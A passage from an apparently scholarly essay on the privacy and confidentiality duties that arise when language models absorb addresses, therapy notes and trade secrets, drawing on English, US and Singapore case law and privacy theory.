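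How much easier the model makes the search depends on how reliably it produces the right answer. Suppose a stalker spends one minute on each query and two minutes checking the address it returns. If each query has a probability *q* of giving the right address, the stalker needs 1/*q* queries on average, which take 3/*q* minutes. With *q* = 0.1, that is half an hour. With *q* = 0.001, it is 50 hours, and finding the leaked database might be quicker. A program could send the queries automatically, and the stalker could skip most of the checking if one address came up much more often than the others.

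An address can therefore stay obscure in practice only if the model memorised it weakly. If an ordinary search for the woman's name already gives her address in the first result, the model adds little to the danger.

### Repeating what many people already know

The third premise is open to question even in the strong sense of "public". The best support for the premise is the *Spycatcher* case. Peter Wright, a former officer of MI5, the British security service, wrote a memoir in breach of his duty of secrecy, and the government tried to stop newspapers from printing its contents. By the time the case reached the House of Lords, the book was on sale abroad and copies were circulating in Britain. The judges refused to stop the newspapers because there was no longer a secret to protect.

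Lord Goff went further, reasoning that a duty of confidence protects secrecy and so ends once the secrecy is gone. He compared this to a zookeeper who wrongfully releases rare birds that nobody can recapture. The keeper may have to pay for the loss, but it makes no sense to say that he must still keep the birds in their cages. Lord Goff was inclined to apply this even to Wright, though he left the point undecided because counsel had not argued it. If the duty survived publication, he said, every bookseller who knew where the book came from would breach confidence by selling it.

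His other limits on the duty also favour answering freely. The duty does not cover useless information or trivia, and a stronger public interest in disclosure can outweigh it. The public interest limit matters most for the memo.

But the same judgment shows that timing matters. *The Sunday Times* printed its first extract on 12 July 1987, two days before the book came out in the United States. The newspaper could argue that the secret was about to be lost anyway, but the Lords still held that it had breached confidence and made it hand over the profits from that extract. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot excuse disclosing a rarely seen recipe by pointing out that the recipe later became famous, especially if the model helped to spread it.

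*Spycatcher* was about state secrets, and judges have treated private life differently. In the UK Supreme Court case *PJS v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2016), a man in the entertainment business wanted to stop a newspaper from reporting his sexual encounters. PJS, as the court called him, had a well-known spouse and young children. The Court of Appeal granted a temporary injunction, which worked for eleven weeks. Then an American magazine named him, and the details spread to other publications, websites and social media. The Court of Appeal lifted the injunction because the story was now widely known.

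The Supreme Court restored the injunction by four votes to one. Lord Neuberger mentioned claims that 20% to 25% of the population knew who PJS was, and accepted that a case based on secrecy alone would probably fail. But he said that privacy also protects people from intrusion, and that newspaper coverage would greatly increase the intrusion on PJS and his family. Lord Mance added that repeating a private fact can be a new wrong, even to people who already know it. So in these cases, the third premise is false in English law.

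Lord Toulson dissented. According to the UKSC Blog, he thought the form of publication should make little difference once information is widely available. The majority did accept that protection can become pointless. In an earlier case, a judge refused Max Mosley an injunction over intimate video footage because several hundred thousand people had already watched it.

The comparison with a chatbot has limits, because the UK Supreme Court was worried about a "media storm" and a chatbot answers one user in private. Another part of Lord Neuberger's reasoning fits better. He thought that without the injunction, people who searched for PJS's name for unrelated reasons would find prominent links to the story. A model could do something similar by mentioning a patient's diagnosis when an employer had asked only about her work. For the woman, the intrusion could be physical, since someone who gets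 her address may come to her door. Disclosing it can be harmful even though her neighbours already know where she lives.

Information is no longer confidential once it has become common knowledge, unless repeating it would intrude on someone's private life. If newspapers everywhere have printed a firm's memo, the firm can't reasonably complain that a model quotes it accurately. If chemists have discussed a firm's process sheet for years and any student can look it up, it is no longer secret, and the firm should seek compensation from the former employee who leaked it. But a developer can't use this defence if its model reveals the process when the sheet has been online for only two days and only a handful of people have read it.

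The clinic notes are different because they are private as well as secret. Even if thousands of people had downloaded them, a patient could still object each time a new employer or acquaintance learned what was in them.

### Whether possession alone wrongs anyone

A patient may also object to the model keeping her notes, even if it never discloses them. Whether her objection holds depends on what privacy is, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about that.

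On *control* accounts, people have privacy to the extent that they can decide who gets information about them. Alan Westin gave the classic statement in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), and the US Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in the rap-sheet case. On *access* accounts, which Ruth Gavison defended in 1980, people lose privacy when others actually learn about them, pay attention to them or get physically close to them. The definition Lord Neuberger quoted in *PJS* is an access account because it treats privacy as freedom from "unwanted access" to information and personal space.

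Lord Goff's example of a dropped diary shows how control and access accounts of privacy differ. Suppose the passer-by takes the diary home, never opens it and returns it the next day. On a control account, the owner lost some privacy that night because a stranger could have read the diary at any time. On an access account, she kept her privacy, despite her worry, because the stranger never read it.

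If training does not count as reading, the clinic notes in the weights are like the unopened diary. On a control account of privacy, the developer has already wronged the patient, or at least continued the wrong the hackers began. On an access account, she loses no further privacy until someone extracts the notes from the model.

Control accounts can seem too broad, because nobody controls what the neighbours notice, and the woman still has her privacy even if the postman remembers her address. A defender can reply that only some kinds of control matter, such as control over what a person disclosed on agreed terms. Access accounts can seem too narrow, because a hacker who steals therapy notes has surely wronged the patients even if he never opens them. Defenders of these accounts can reply that the wrong is theft, or exposing the patients to a risk, rather than a loss of privacy.

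Silent use is harder for an access account to explain. If the notes lead a model to rank a former patient below another job candidate, the employer learns nothing about her therapy, but what she said there has still counted against her. A defender of the access account has to say the wrong is unfair treatment, not a breach of privacy. This is coherent, but it leaves out the patient's most natural complaint, that she told these things to a therapist and they affected her job application.

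Some evidence suggests that people care more about companies holding their information than about machines processing it. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults who had used AI assistants, and found that when they disclosed something, they saw the assistant as a listener that would not judge them, but the company behind it as an organisation that kept their data. Their paper also cites a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images. These people were choosing what to do with their own documents, a choice the patient never had. Their preferences don't prove that holding someone's information is wrong, but they suggest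 that the patient's objection is common.

The two accounts lead to different remedies. If privacy depends on access, a developer that reliably keeps the notes out of every answer has protected the patient's privacy. If it depends on control, she also has a reason to demand their removal. The difference is smaller in practice, because fine-tuning or a new prompt can bring hidden text out, so even someone who cares only about access has a reason to want the notes removed. The chemical firm has a weaker complaint, since it has no private life and a recipe that a model never reveals or uses does it no harm.

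## Whether a model can owe anything, and who answers for it

A patient who objects to a company keeping her therapy notes thinks the company is wronging her in particular. She has in mind what philosophers call a *directed duty*, a duty owed to a particular person. In an example from de Kenessey (2019), someone who gleefully stamps on your sandcastle has done something wrong and has also wronged you.

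Who a duty is owed to determines who has standing to complain if it is broken. Anyone may disapprove of a company that reveals therapy notes, but only the patient can accept an apology or release the company from the duty by giving permission. Her clinic clearly owes her such a duty, but it is less clear whether a model that absorbed the notes can owe her anything and, if it can't, whether somebody else does.

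### The sceptical argument

The case against the model owing her anything is short:

1. Only moral agents can owe duties.
2. Present models are not moral agents.
3. So a model owes third parties nothing.

A *moral agent* can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral agency from moral status, which belongs to anything that others can wrong. A baby has moral status but isn't a moral agent. The sceptical argument concerns only agency. Few people would dispute its first premise, since a falling branch can break someone's leg without wronging them.

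Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends the second premise. Keshet argues that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action, recognise the action as its own and answer for it. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend meets these conditions, while someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure does not. Keshet adds that commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models, and that choosing tokens at random does not change this. On this view, a model that refuses 999 times to give the woman's address and then gives it has not changed its mind, because it never endorsed either answer.

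Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, warns in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016) against the "homunculus fallacy," the belief that a program contains a little person with good or bad intentions.

Keshet's argument relies heavily on a description of how models work, and part of that description is out of date. Keshet states that sampling plays no part in training, but post-training uses answers that the model has sampled. More generally, a description of a human brain as cells passing signals to one another would not include reasons or commitments either, yet people have them. Keshet considers and rejects the view that the right functional organisation is enough for agency, but many philosophers hold it.

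*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses "accommodating" to describe philosophers who think an AI system could in principle have the rationality and normative judgement that moral agency requires. Suppose someone asks a model for a woman's address, and the model considers who might want to know and what they could do to her, then declines. If it did so reliably, however people worded the request, an accommodating philosopher could say that it was enough of an agent to owe her restraint. One obstacle is that models can argue from several incompatible moral viewpoints, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out. A model that withholds the address in one conversation and defends publishing it in the next has no settled view that anyone could hold it to.

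A cautious sceptic can avoid this dispute by claiming only that nobody can *show* that present models are moral agents. That supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show that a model owes third parties anything. The practical result for the woman is much the same, because she needs a claim that she can establish. Even if the accommodating view is correct, the model has no money to compensate her, and she would still need the developer to change it.

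### Why the developer can still owe a duty

The sceptical argument is about models and doesn't excuse the people who make them. A clinic that keeps patients' notes in a filing cabinet has a duty to those patients to lock it, even though the cabinet itself owes them nothing. A developer can likewise owe patients a duty and carry it out by training the model to have a suitable *disposition*, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way. Keshet agrees that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

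*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law should attribute the conduct of AI systems, which it calls "non-personal agents", to identifiable human principals. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that making AI systems legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can question, prosecute and replace, but an AI agent may have no such officeholder behind it.

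English law currently gives the model no duties. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, published a non-binding statement on liability for harm that AI causes. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the panel's conclusion that an AI system cannot owe duties or incur liability. This means nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system the way an employer is for an employee's wrongs. A developer therefore has to answer for its own failures, such as careless training or testing.

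This reply works best while the developer controls the model. Once the developer releases the weights publicly, anyone can fine-tune the disposition away. Training is also imprecise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, acknowledges that a model's behaviour might not match the document. So a developer has a duty to test whether training produced the right disposition, as well as to aim for it.

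Others start from the job the model does. A clinic's receptionist must not read patients' notes to callers, and patients can reasonably expect the same discretion from a chatbot that replaces the receptionist. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to law, arguing that developers should build AI agents for high-stakes settings to be loyal to their principals only within legal bounds. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an experienced professional and want it to give weight to the interests of people it does not take instructions from.

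A role can set a standard regardless of what fills it, so people who disagree about moral agency can still use this approach. But it doesn't identify who wronged the patient when the chatbot falls short. A sceptic can agree that the chatbot gave a bad answer, as a calculator might, and still deny that it wronged anyone. The patient's complaint then has to be against the clinic that gave the chatbot the job or the developer that offered it as fit for the job.

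### What a third party can claim without a promise

The woman may never have heard of the developer, and it never promised her anything. She could still have a claim on one of three grounds.

A promise is the weakest basis for the duty. Developers publish rules about how their models should treat private information, and critics can fairly hold them to those rules. But a promise creates a duty to the person who receives it, and the woman received none. If her claim depended on the published rules, the developer could end it by changing them.

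Protection from harm is a better ground because it needs no agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child's claim not to be abused, which exists without any contract and binds everyone. The woman's claim that others should not help a stalker find her is of the same kind. The chemical firm must also show that the harm was wrongfully caused, since competitors lawfully take each other's customers every day.

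The firm can show that by pointing to an existing restriction. Its former employee had a duty to keep the recipe secret, and on Lord Goff's account of confidence, a stranger who has notice of such a duty must respect it too. The patient can make the same argument about what she told her therapist. The firm behind the memo can also point to a restriction, but the people its product injured have a competing claim.

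These grounds require the developer to know different things. To protect people from harm, it has to anticipate the kind of harm its model could do, but it doesn't need to have heard of the particular woman. It can respect a restriction only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the restriction exists.

### Information fiduciaries

Some legal scholars would give companies stricter duties than these. A *fiduciary* is entrusted with something valuable and must act loyally and carefully in the interest of the person who entrusted it. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, observes that doctors, lawyers and accountants are fiduciaries for information, so they may not disclose or use a client's information to the client's disadvantage. He proposes similar duties for some online companies, whose users depend on them and have to trust them with sensitive details. The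 duties would apply even if the company had promised nothing in its terms of service.

This would help people who type secrets into a chatbot, but it would do much less for the people they write about. Balkin derives the duty from a relationship of trust. He contrasts the professional with a "perfect stranger", who might have a constitutional right in the United States to disclose the same information. The woman trusted the online shop with her address, so the shop might be her information fiduciary, but the AI company is a stranger to her. If a user tells a chatbot about her brother's addiction, the company would likewise owe loyalty to her but not to him.

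Harold Feld, in LPE Project's *Privacy legislation, not common law duties*, argues that fiduciary relationships are exceptional and that the information fiduciary proposal covers too few companies. Lina Khan and David Pozen think it could fix at most a small fraction of the problems with online platforms. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes and responds to them.

A duty of loyalty is hard to extend to everyone the data describes. *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries* discusses a version in which businesses owe limited fiduciary duties to their "data subjects", the people their data is about. But a developer's training data mentions millions of people whose interests conflict, and the developer can't be loyal to both the firm in the memo and the people the firm injured. It can avoid exposing any of them to unjustified harm, which is an ordinary duty of care.

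Balkin's 2016 essay offers strangers something closer to this. Businesses that are not a person's fiduciaries would still have a duty to the public not to commit "algorithmic nuisance", which means using computing power to shift the harms of their activities onto other people. He compares it to pollution. The comparison fits absorbed information well, because the developer and its users benefit from a model trained on everything, while the woman bears the risk. It also explains why she can object without having been a customer.

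### Whether the developer knows what the model can reproduce

If a duty depends on notice, it is unclear whether a developer counts as knowing a recipe that is encoded in its model's weights but that no employee has read.

Courts have long faced a similar problem with companies, which have no minds. They use rules of *attribution* to treat the knowledge of certain people, such as a director, as the company's own. But attribution requires someone who knows, and perhaps nobody at the developer has ever seen the process sheet. A company can own a warehouse without knowing what a document stored there says. The developer is in some ways worse placed to find out than the warehouse owner, who can open the boxes and read what is inside.

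The closest judicial discussion is in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, a dispute about cryptocurrency. Quoine ran a trading platform, and B2C2 traded on it using software written by a Mr Boonen, who had programmed it to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each when the platform had few or no other orders. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems removed most of the orders and made the platform automatically buy ether for two other customers at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

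Quoine argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew, or should have known. But no human knew about the trades until they had happened. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared the software to a kitchen blender and held that what mattered was what the programmer knew when he wrote it. The judge left open how the law should treat an AI that "could be said to have a mind of its own".

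On appeal, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) also looked to the programmer, and made two points that bear on AI developers:

- The programmer did not need to foresee the exact mistake. It would be enough if he knew, or should have known, that only someone making that type of mistake would accept the offer, and meant to take advantage of it.
- Knowledge gained later also counts, up to the time of the contract. Otherwise someone could discover a mistake, leave the program running and profit from it.

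The majority found that Boonen had neither foreseen such a mistake nor set out to exploit one, so Quoine lost. Lord Mance, who also sat in *PJS*, dissented. According to Asia Law Network, he thought the law had to be adapted to algorithms and AI.

The case concerned contracts, and the software did exactly what Boonen had programmed it to do. He chose the price of 10 bitcoin, but nobody at an AI company chose to teach a model the temperature range in the process sheet. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* therefore casts doubt on whether the programmer's knowledge is the right test for systems that learn.

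The Court of Appeal's two points still suggest a sensible answer. Developers know that web data includes leaked files and that models can reproduce some of what they learn, which is a good reason to filter the data and test the model. But they can't identify one temperature range among millions as a secret from that general knowledge alone. If the chemical firm then writes to the developer and identifies the sheet, the developer has specific notice and can no longer rely on having been unaware of the secret when it trained the model.

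The Singapore courts, like Lord Goff, treat people who shut their eyes to the obvious as if they knew it. A developer comes close to this if it leaves complaints unread or cancels a test because the test might find something, but not if it merely leaves most of the training data unread.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) recommends objective standards of conduct, out of concern that rules based on intention could let people escape liability by acting through AI. This would largely avoid the question of what anyone knew. For absorbed information, a court would ask what precautions a reasonable developer would have taken. This approach is attractive for the address, where the danger is obvious in advance, but less helpful for the process sheet, because the developer may have no way to recognise the secret that needs protecting.

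### Dividing responsibility

Several parties can be responsible for the same harm, and one party's guilt does not excuse another. The hackers who stole the shop's database are still to blame if a model later reveals the address, as is the former employee who posted the recipe if a model repeats it.

Suppose a stalker gets the woman's address from a chatbot. The stalker is the worst wrongdoer, and English law may hold no one else liable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the UK taskforce thinks developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless it was obviously dangerous or they failed to prevent misuse when they should have. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable. The taskforce did not consider data protection law,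 which may give the woman more recourse.

Morally, the developer has a weaker excuse. It can easily foresee that people will ask where private individuals live, and OpenAI already trains its models to refuse such requests. A developer that made no such effort would share responsibility for what the stalker did, even if it had never heard of this woman. If it had ignored a complaint from her, its share would be much larger.

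The deploying business's share of the responsibility depends on what it built. A firm that uses the model to run a people-finding service, and instructs it to supply home addresses, has created much of the danger. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that the taskforce considers developers of narrowly targeted applications more likely to be liable than developers of general-purpose models. A bakery whose ordering chatbot unexpectedly gives out someone's home address has done much less wrong, though it should report the problem and switch the feature off if the developer can't fix it.

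In the case of the process sheet, the user may be innocent. An engineer at a rival firm who asks how to improve a reaction, and gets a temperature range with no source, has no reason to suspect a leak. Neither does the business that supplied the chatbot, unless it fine-tuned the model on the leaked file, in which case it should bear the same responsibility as a developer. But an engineer who asks for the other firm's unpublished recipe by name knows the information is confidential, and is responsible for using the answer.

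Before the chemical firm complains, the developer is responsible only for taking reasonable precautions, and its model may have absorbed the sheet even if it took them all. In that case, only the firm's former employee is to blame for the loss. Once the firm has identified the sheet and shown that it is secret, most of the responsibility for later disclosures falls on the developer, because it is the only one of the four that can change the model. The model has no share of the responsibility on the sceptical view, and on the accommodating view it might have one only if it had some indication that the recipe was secret, which models often lack.

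## What professionals owe when information was entrusted to them or reached them by mistake

Anthropic compares its model to an experienced professional, so the professions' rules are a natural place to look for what a model or its developer owes. Those rules depend heavily on whether someone confided in the professional or the information arrived by accident.

### What clients and patients confide

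The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers that nearly every US state has adopted with changes. Model Rule 1.6 forbids a lawyer to reveal information relating to the representation of a client unless the client agrees, expressly or by implication, or a listed exception applies. One exception permits disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. The duty covers everything the lawyer learns about the client's case, including from other people, and continues after the case ends.

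Doctors have a similar duty, which goes back to the Hippocratic Oath. A doctor can discuss a patient with the colleagues who are treating her, and the law may require the doctor to report some infectious diseases, but otherwise the doctor usually needs the patient's permission to share her information.

People usually justify these duties in two ways. The first is that the client spoke because the lawyer had promised to keep quiet, so revealing what she said would betray her trust. The second is that society benefits when people can speak freely. If patients feared exposure, they would hide symptoms and receive worse care.

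Trust can't explain what an AI developer owes to strangers, who never confided in it. The argument that confidentiality lets people speak freely works a little better. A patient who hears that therapy notes have turned up in a chatbot's answers may tell her own therapist less, even if she has never used a chatbot. But this argument is weak for the address and the process sheet, because the woman had to give her address to receive her parcels and the firm's staff need a written recipe.

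Rule 1.6 would also be far too broad for a model. A lawyer can stay silent about everything to do with her clients because she has a limited number of them. A model that owed the same duty to everyone in its training data could not tell a user who won an election.

The lawyer's duty matters before the information reaches the developer. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates that state's lawyers, advises them not to put confidential information into an AI tool that may train on it. If a lawyer ignores this advice, the client can complain that the lawyer betrayed her. The developer's position is closer to that of someone who opens a letter meant for somebody else.

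### Documents that reach the wrong lawyer

Lawyers have rules for that situation too, because opposing sides exchange huge numbers of documents and sometimes send the wrong ones. Part (b) of the ABA's *Rule 4.4* works as follows:

1. A lawyer receives a document that relates to a client's case.
2. The lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that the sender sent it by mistake.
3. The lawyer must promptly notify the sender.

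The rule does not require the lawyer to stop reading or return the document. Ezel summarises a 2005 ABA opinion that leaves voluntary return to the lawyer's professional judgement and treats whether the lawyer must return the document as a question of law.

Some jurisdictions require more. Arizona's version, in vLex's *Ethical Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Others*, also requires the lawyer to preserve the status quo for a reasonable time so that the sender can take protective measures. Under the D.C. Bar's *Rule 4.4*, a lawyer who learns of the mistake before examining the document must not read it, and must notify the sender and follow the sender's instructions about returning or destroying it.

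California's rule comes from its courts, and the leading case is the state supreme court's *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007). Several people had sued Mitsubishi after one of its cars rolled over on a freeway. The company's lawyer, James Yukevich, held a six-hour strategy meeting with a colleague and two expert witnesses, and printed a single copy of the notes. The 12 pages had a date but no confidentiality label. Less than two weeks later, Yukevich left his case file in a conference room at the office of the opposing lawyer, Raymond Johnson, and Johnson ended up with the notes. Yukevich insisted that someone had taken them from the file. Johnson said a court reporter had given them to him by accident. The trial court found that Mitsubishi had not proved that the notes were taken from the file, and treated them as having reached Johnson inadvertently.

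Johnson admitted that he realised within a minute or two that the notes concerned the defence and that Yukevich had not meant to produce them. He copied them anyway, made his own notes on them and gave copies to his fellow lawyers and experts. A week later he used them to question one of Mitsubishi's experts. The trial court disqualified the lawyers and experts on Johnson's side, and the Supreme Court of California upheld the order.

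The court held that a lawyer in this position may read no more than needed to establish that the document is privileged (legally protected from disclosure to the other side), and must then notify the opposing lawyer immediately. The two sides can agree on what happens next or go to court. Johnson could not rely on the missing label, because the test is whether a reasonably competent lawyer would have concluded that the document was privileged.

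The judgment also limits the duty. "Mere exposure" to an opponent's secrets is not enough to disqualify a lawyer, since otherwise anyone could remove an opposing lawyer by mailing them secrets. Johnson's side lost its lawyers because of how they used the notes. The Supreme Court of California also distinguished an earlier case, *Aerojet* (1993), in which a lawyer received an opposing firm's memo and learned of a witness from it. He was free to question that witness, because a witness's identity is not privileged. Similarly, if the process sheet mentions a boiling point that appears in any chemistry textbook, the firm can't object when a model states it.

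The ABA's wording fits the four cases imperfectly because it covers documents sent by mistake, whereas the hackers and the former employee published the documents on purpose. Like Johnson, the developer may have done nothing wrong to get the information, but its later conduct can still be wrong.

### Strangers in English law

English law has no special rule for lawyers here, because Lord Goff's duty binds any stranger who has notice. In the High Court case *Primary Group (UK) Ltd v Royal Bank of Scotland plc* (2014), Mr Justice Arnold held that courts should use Megarry's reasonable-person test to decide whether a recipient had notice.

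The bank had commissioned accountants' reports on Primary, an insurance group that had borrowed from it. It then showed the reports to its insurance subsidiary, which competed with some of Primary's companies. The subsidiary's staff knew that the reports were confidential, but Arnold held that they had not breached confidence, because they could assume that senior bankers were allowed to consult the subsidiary. The bank had broken its contract with Primary and had to pay £5,000. Nobody at the subsidiary had misused the reports, but Arnold thought Primary should be compensated for the risk of misuse, including unconscious misuse. Silent use by a model creates a similar risk for the chemical firm, although the firm has no contract with the developer.

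Arnold also quoted *Imerman v Tchenguiz* (2010), in which the Court of Appeal said that examining, copying or keeping a document without permission would be a breach of confidence if one knew, or ought to have known, that its contents were confidential. This helps the patient who objects to a company keeping her notes even if nobody reads them. But the judges had no reason to consider whether a model's weights count as a copy of a document they can reproduce.

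In *Vestergaard Frandsen A/S v Bestnet Europe Limited* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered whether someone was liable for a misuse of trade secrets she did not know about. Vestergaard made long-lasting insecticidal mosquito nets. Two employees, Trine Sig and Torben Larsen, left to start a competing business, and a consultant named Ole Skovmand developed its net using Vestergaard's trade secrets. Mrs Sig never had the secrets herself, and she learned that Skovmand had used them only at some point during the litigation. The trial judge, Arnold again, held her liable. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal.

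Lord Neuberger reasoned that breach of confidence ultimately depends on conscience. According to The In-House Lawyer, he said that people who acquire a secret without realising it is confidential become bound once someone tells them, or they otherwise appreciate, that it is. A court can then order them not to use it or pass it on, but they do not owe damages for the time when they were innocently unaware.

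Vestergaard also argued that Mrs Sig had been "playing with fire" by starting a rival business with these colleagues. Lord Neuberger replied that taking a risk was not enough to make her liable. Tomlinson (2013) explains in *Vestergaard Frandsen v Bestnet Europe* that someone who assists another person's misuse would normally have to know about it, though "blind-eye knowledge" counts.

A developer can take some comfort from this, because although it knows that a large scrape of the web will probably contain some stolen files, Mrs Sig took a risk too. The comparison is imperfect, since she never acquired the secrets, while a model that has memorised the process sheet can supply its contents to anyone. The developer is more like someone who acquires a secret without recognising it, so its duty begins when the chemical firm writes to it.

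However, a recipient can sometimes owe a duty of confidence before any letter arrives. NIPC Law's *Confidential Information* (2021) discusses a travel company that received a list of more than 200 contacts from a man who had worked for a competitor. The trial judge thought the list was too long for him to have memorised. The company appealed over what counts as notice and lost. The Court of Appeal held that a recipient can be bound if a reasonable person would have asked whether the information was confidential and the recipient did not ask. A developer that buys a failed company's internal emails has an obvious reason to ask, but it has no such reason when it collects one page among billions in a web crawl.

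A recipient who didn't know that information was confidential may still face claims other than breach of confidence. Lewis Silkin's *Sporting data in the spotlight* (2020) describes a dispute over live racing information in which the company SIS was not liable for breach of confidence because it neither knew nor should have known that the information was confidential. The Court of Appeal still held SIS liable for conspiring with bookmakers to injure the claimant by unlawful means, though the judges disagreed on this point.

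### Researchers who use hacked data

Researchers sometimes know that a dataset came from a hack and have to decide whether to use it. *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (Ienca and Vayena, 2021) treats such research as ethically problematic but allows exceptions that meet six requirements. In *Ethical Conundrums*, Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025) applied these requirements to a study of violent far-right extremists, for which they wanted to use the hacked contents of two websites: Iron March, a neo-fascist discussion board with more than 1,500 accounts, and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, with more than 40 million posts.

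Their university's ethics committee approved the project. A developer that knew its training data included the clinic notes would find it much harder to meet the same requirements.

| Requirement | Waldek and colleagues, on the extremist sites | A developer, on the clinic notes |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | The findings may help to prevent violence | The model improves very little, and patients could suffer serious harm |
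| No other source would do | Neither dataset has an equivalent | Published textbooks and case studies also cover therapy |
| Consent | The committee waived it | Nobody asked the patients |
| Traceability | The team recorded where it got the data | The developer may not know which site the notes came from |
| Privacy | The team replaces usernames and avoids quotations | Masking names leaves the patients' stories |
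| Ethics approval | The committee gave it | A private company often needs none |

The comparison is a little unfair to developers, since the requirements assume that someone has chosen one hacked dataset. A developer that collects billions of pages did not choose the notes in that way. Once it learns they are there, though, it can choose whether to train the next model on them.

Some researchers object to using hacked data even for good purposes. Waldek and colleagues cite Post's view that using it without the victims' consent violates them again, and the worry that research may condone or encourage hacking. They reply that asking for consent can also do harm. Researchers would first have to identify the users, and someone who had left an extremist movement might react to a letter with shame or fear, or even rejoin the movement. This is a good reason not to write to everyone, but not writing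 means that a committee decides on behalf of people who don't know they are in the data.

Other researchers have decided not to use hacked data at all. In *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* (Data & Society, 2016), Poor and Davidson examine a breach of the crowdfunding site Patreon. According to Waldek and colleagues, they declined to use the Patreon data because they wanted it but did not need it, since they had found similar information elsewhere. A developer who applied the same test to the clinic notes would have to leave them out.

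Boustead and Herr, in *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, recommend looking at how the data became public. That would distinguish the memo, if an employee leaked it to warn people, from therapy notes that criminals posted online.

Archivists can also keep a dataset but restrict who can see it. The Iron March data first appeared on the Internet Archive, which no longer has it, though copies remain easy to find. Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that archives leaked files, holds the Gab data and gives the full set only to journalists and researchers whose identity it has verified. A public chatbot can rarely identify who is asking, and a developer that releases a model's weights gives up all control over access.

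### Applying the recipient's duties to a model

Together, these rules suggest a sequence for anyone who receives confidential information by accident: notice, stop reading, tell the owner, return or destroy the document, and do not use what it contained. Few of the rules require every step; the ABA's, for example, ends with telling the sender.

A lawyer can recognise a misdirected document on the first page and stop reading, but training has already changed a model's weights before it answers anyone, so *notice* comes too late. The model can still recognise some confidential material as it produces an answer. A developer could reasonably borrow the *Rico* standard and aim for a model that recognises whatever a competent professional would. Such a model would recognise that a therapist's account of a session is confidential, but not that a particular temperature range is secret.

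A user might tell the model that the recipe it just gave is stolen. The warning would not carry over to the next user's conversation, and the user might be lying. The firm behind the memo would have a strong reason to tell chatbots that the memo must stay secret. The developer has to receive such claims, ask for evidence and make any correction permanent. A court order can settle some doubts. 5RB's *Breach of confidence* mentions a 2026 case, *ZAB v Persons Unknown*, in which a company obtained an injunction after someone put some of its stolen data online. A company with such an order could send it to developers, who could hardly deny having notice.

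It is too late for the model to stop reading what it learned in training, but it can stop reproducing it. If a user pastes in the opening of a clinic note and asks for the rest, a model that recognises the note after writing one sentence can stop there. The duty to read no more than necessary also applies to the developer's staff. When they investigate the clinic's complaint, they could have a program compare the model's outputs with the originals and report only the number of matches, so no employee reads about the patients.

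The lawyers' rule on *telling the owner* needs a small change, because the "sender" of the clinic notes is the hacker. The California decision in *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors Corp.* has better wording, requiring the lawyer to notify the party entitled to the privilege. A model usually has no way to contact the clinic. If it instead told the user that it remembered the clinic's notes on a particular woman, it would reveal that she had been a patient there. The developer can write to the clinic, which knows its patients and can judge how to tell them. For the process sheet, this step may be unnecessary, since the developer will probably learn of the problem from the firm itself.

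*Returning* the clinic notes would achieve little, because the clinic still has the originals. The developer can *destroy* its stored copy of the training file, but this does not change the model's weights, and removing the notes from those is much harder. Arizona's duty to preserve the status quo suggests that the developer should block the notes from the model's outputs at once and argue about a permanent remedy afterwards.

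The duty *not to use* the information is hard even for people to keep. The trial court in *Rico* thought that "the bell cannot be 'unrung'", so it removed everyone who had studied the notes from the case. New lawyers could take over because the clients apparently hadn't seen the notes, and the court ordered the old team not to pass anything on. The equivalent for a model would be to withdraw it and train another without the document.

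That would be excessive for a single recipe that the model absorbed innocently, and the rule that mere exposure does not disqualify a lawyer supports this conclusion. The chemical firm can more reasonably demand that the developer block the recipe now and leave the sheet out of the next model it trains. If the developer ignored the firm's letter and kept selling access to a model that gave out the recipe, it would be behaving as Johnson did, and the firm would have a much stronger case for forcing the developer to withdraw the model.

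The model's part is therefore small. It should recognise confidential information where it can and withhold it when answering. The developer has to do the rest, including checking complaints and contacting the information's owners. It also needs to give people who have never used its products somewhere to write, and have someone read what they send.

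## Trade secrets held by someone who did not steal them

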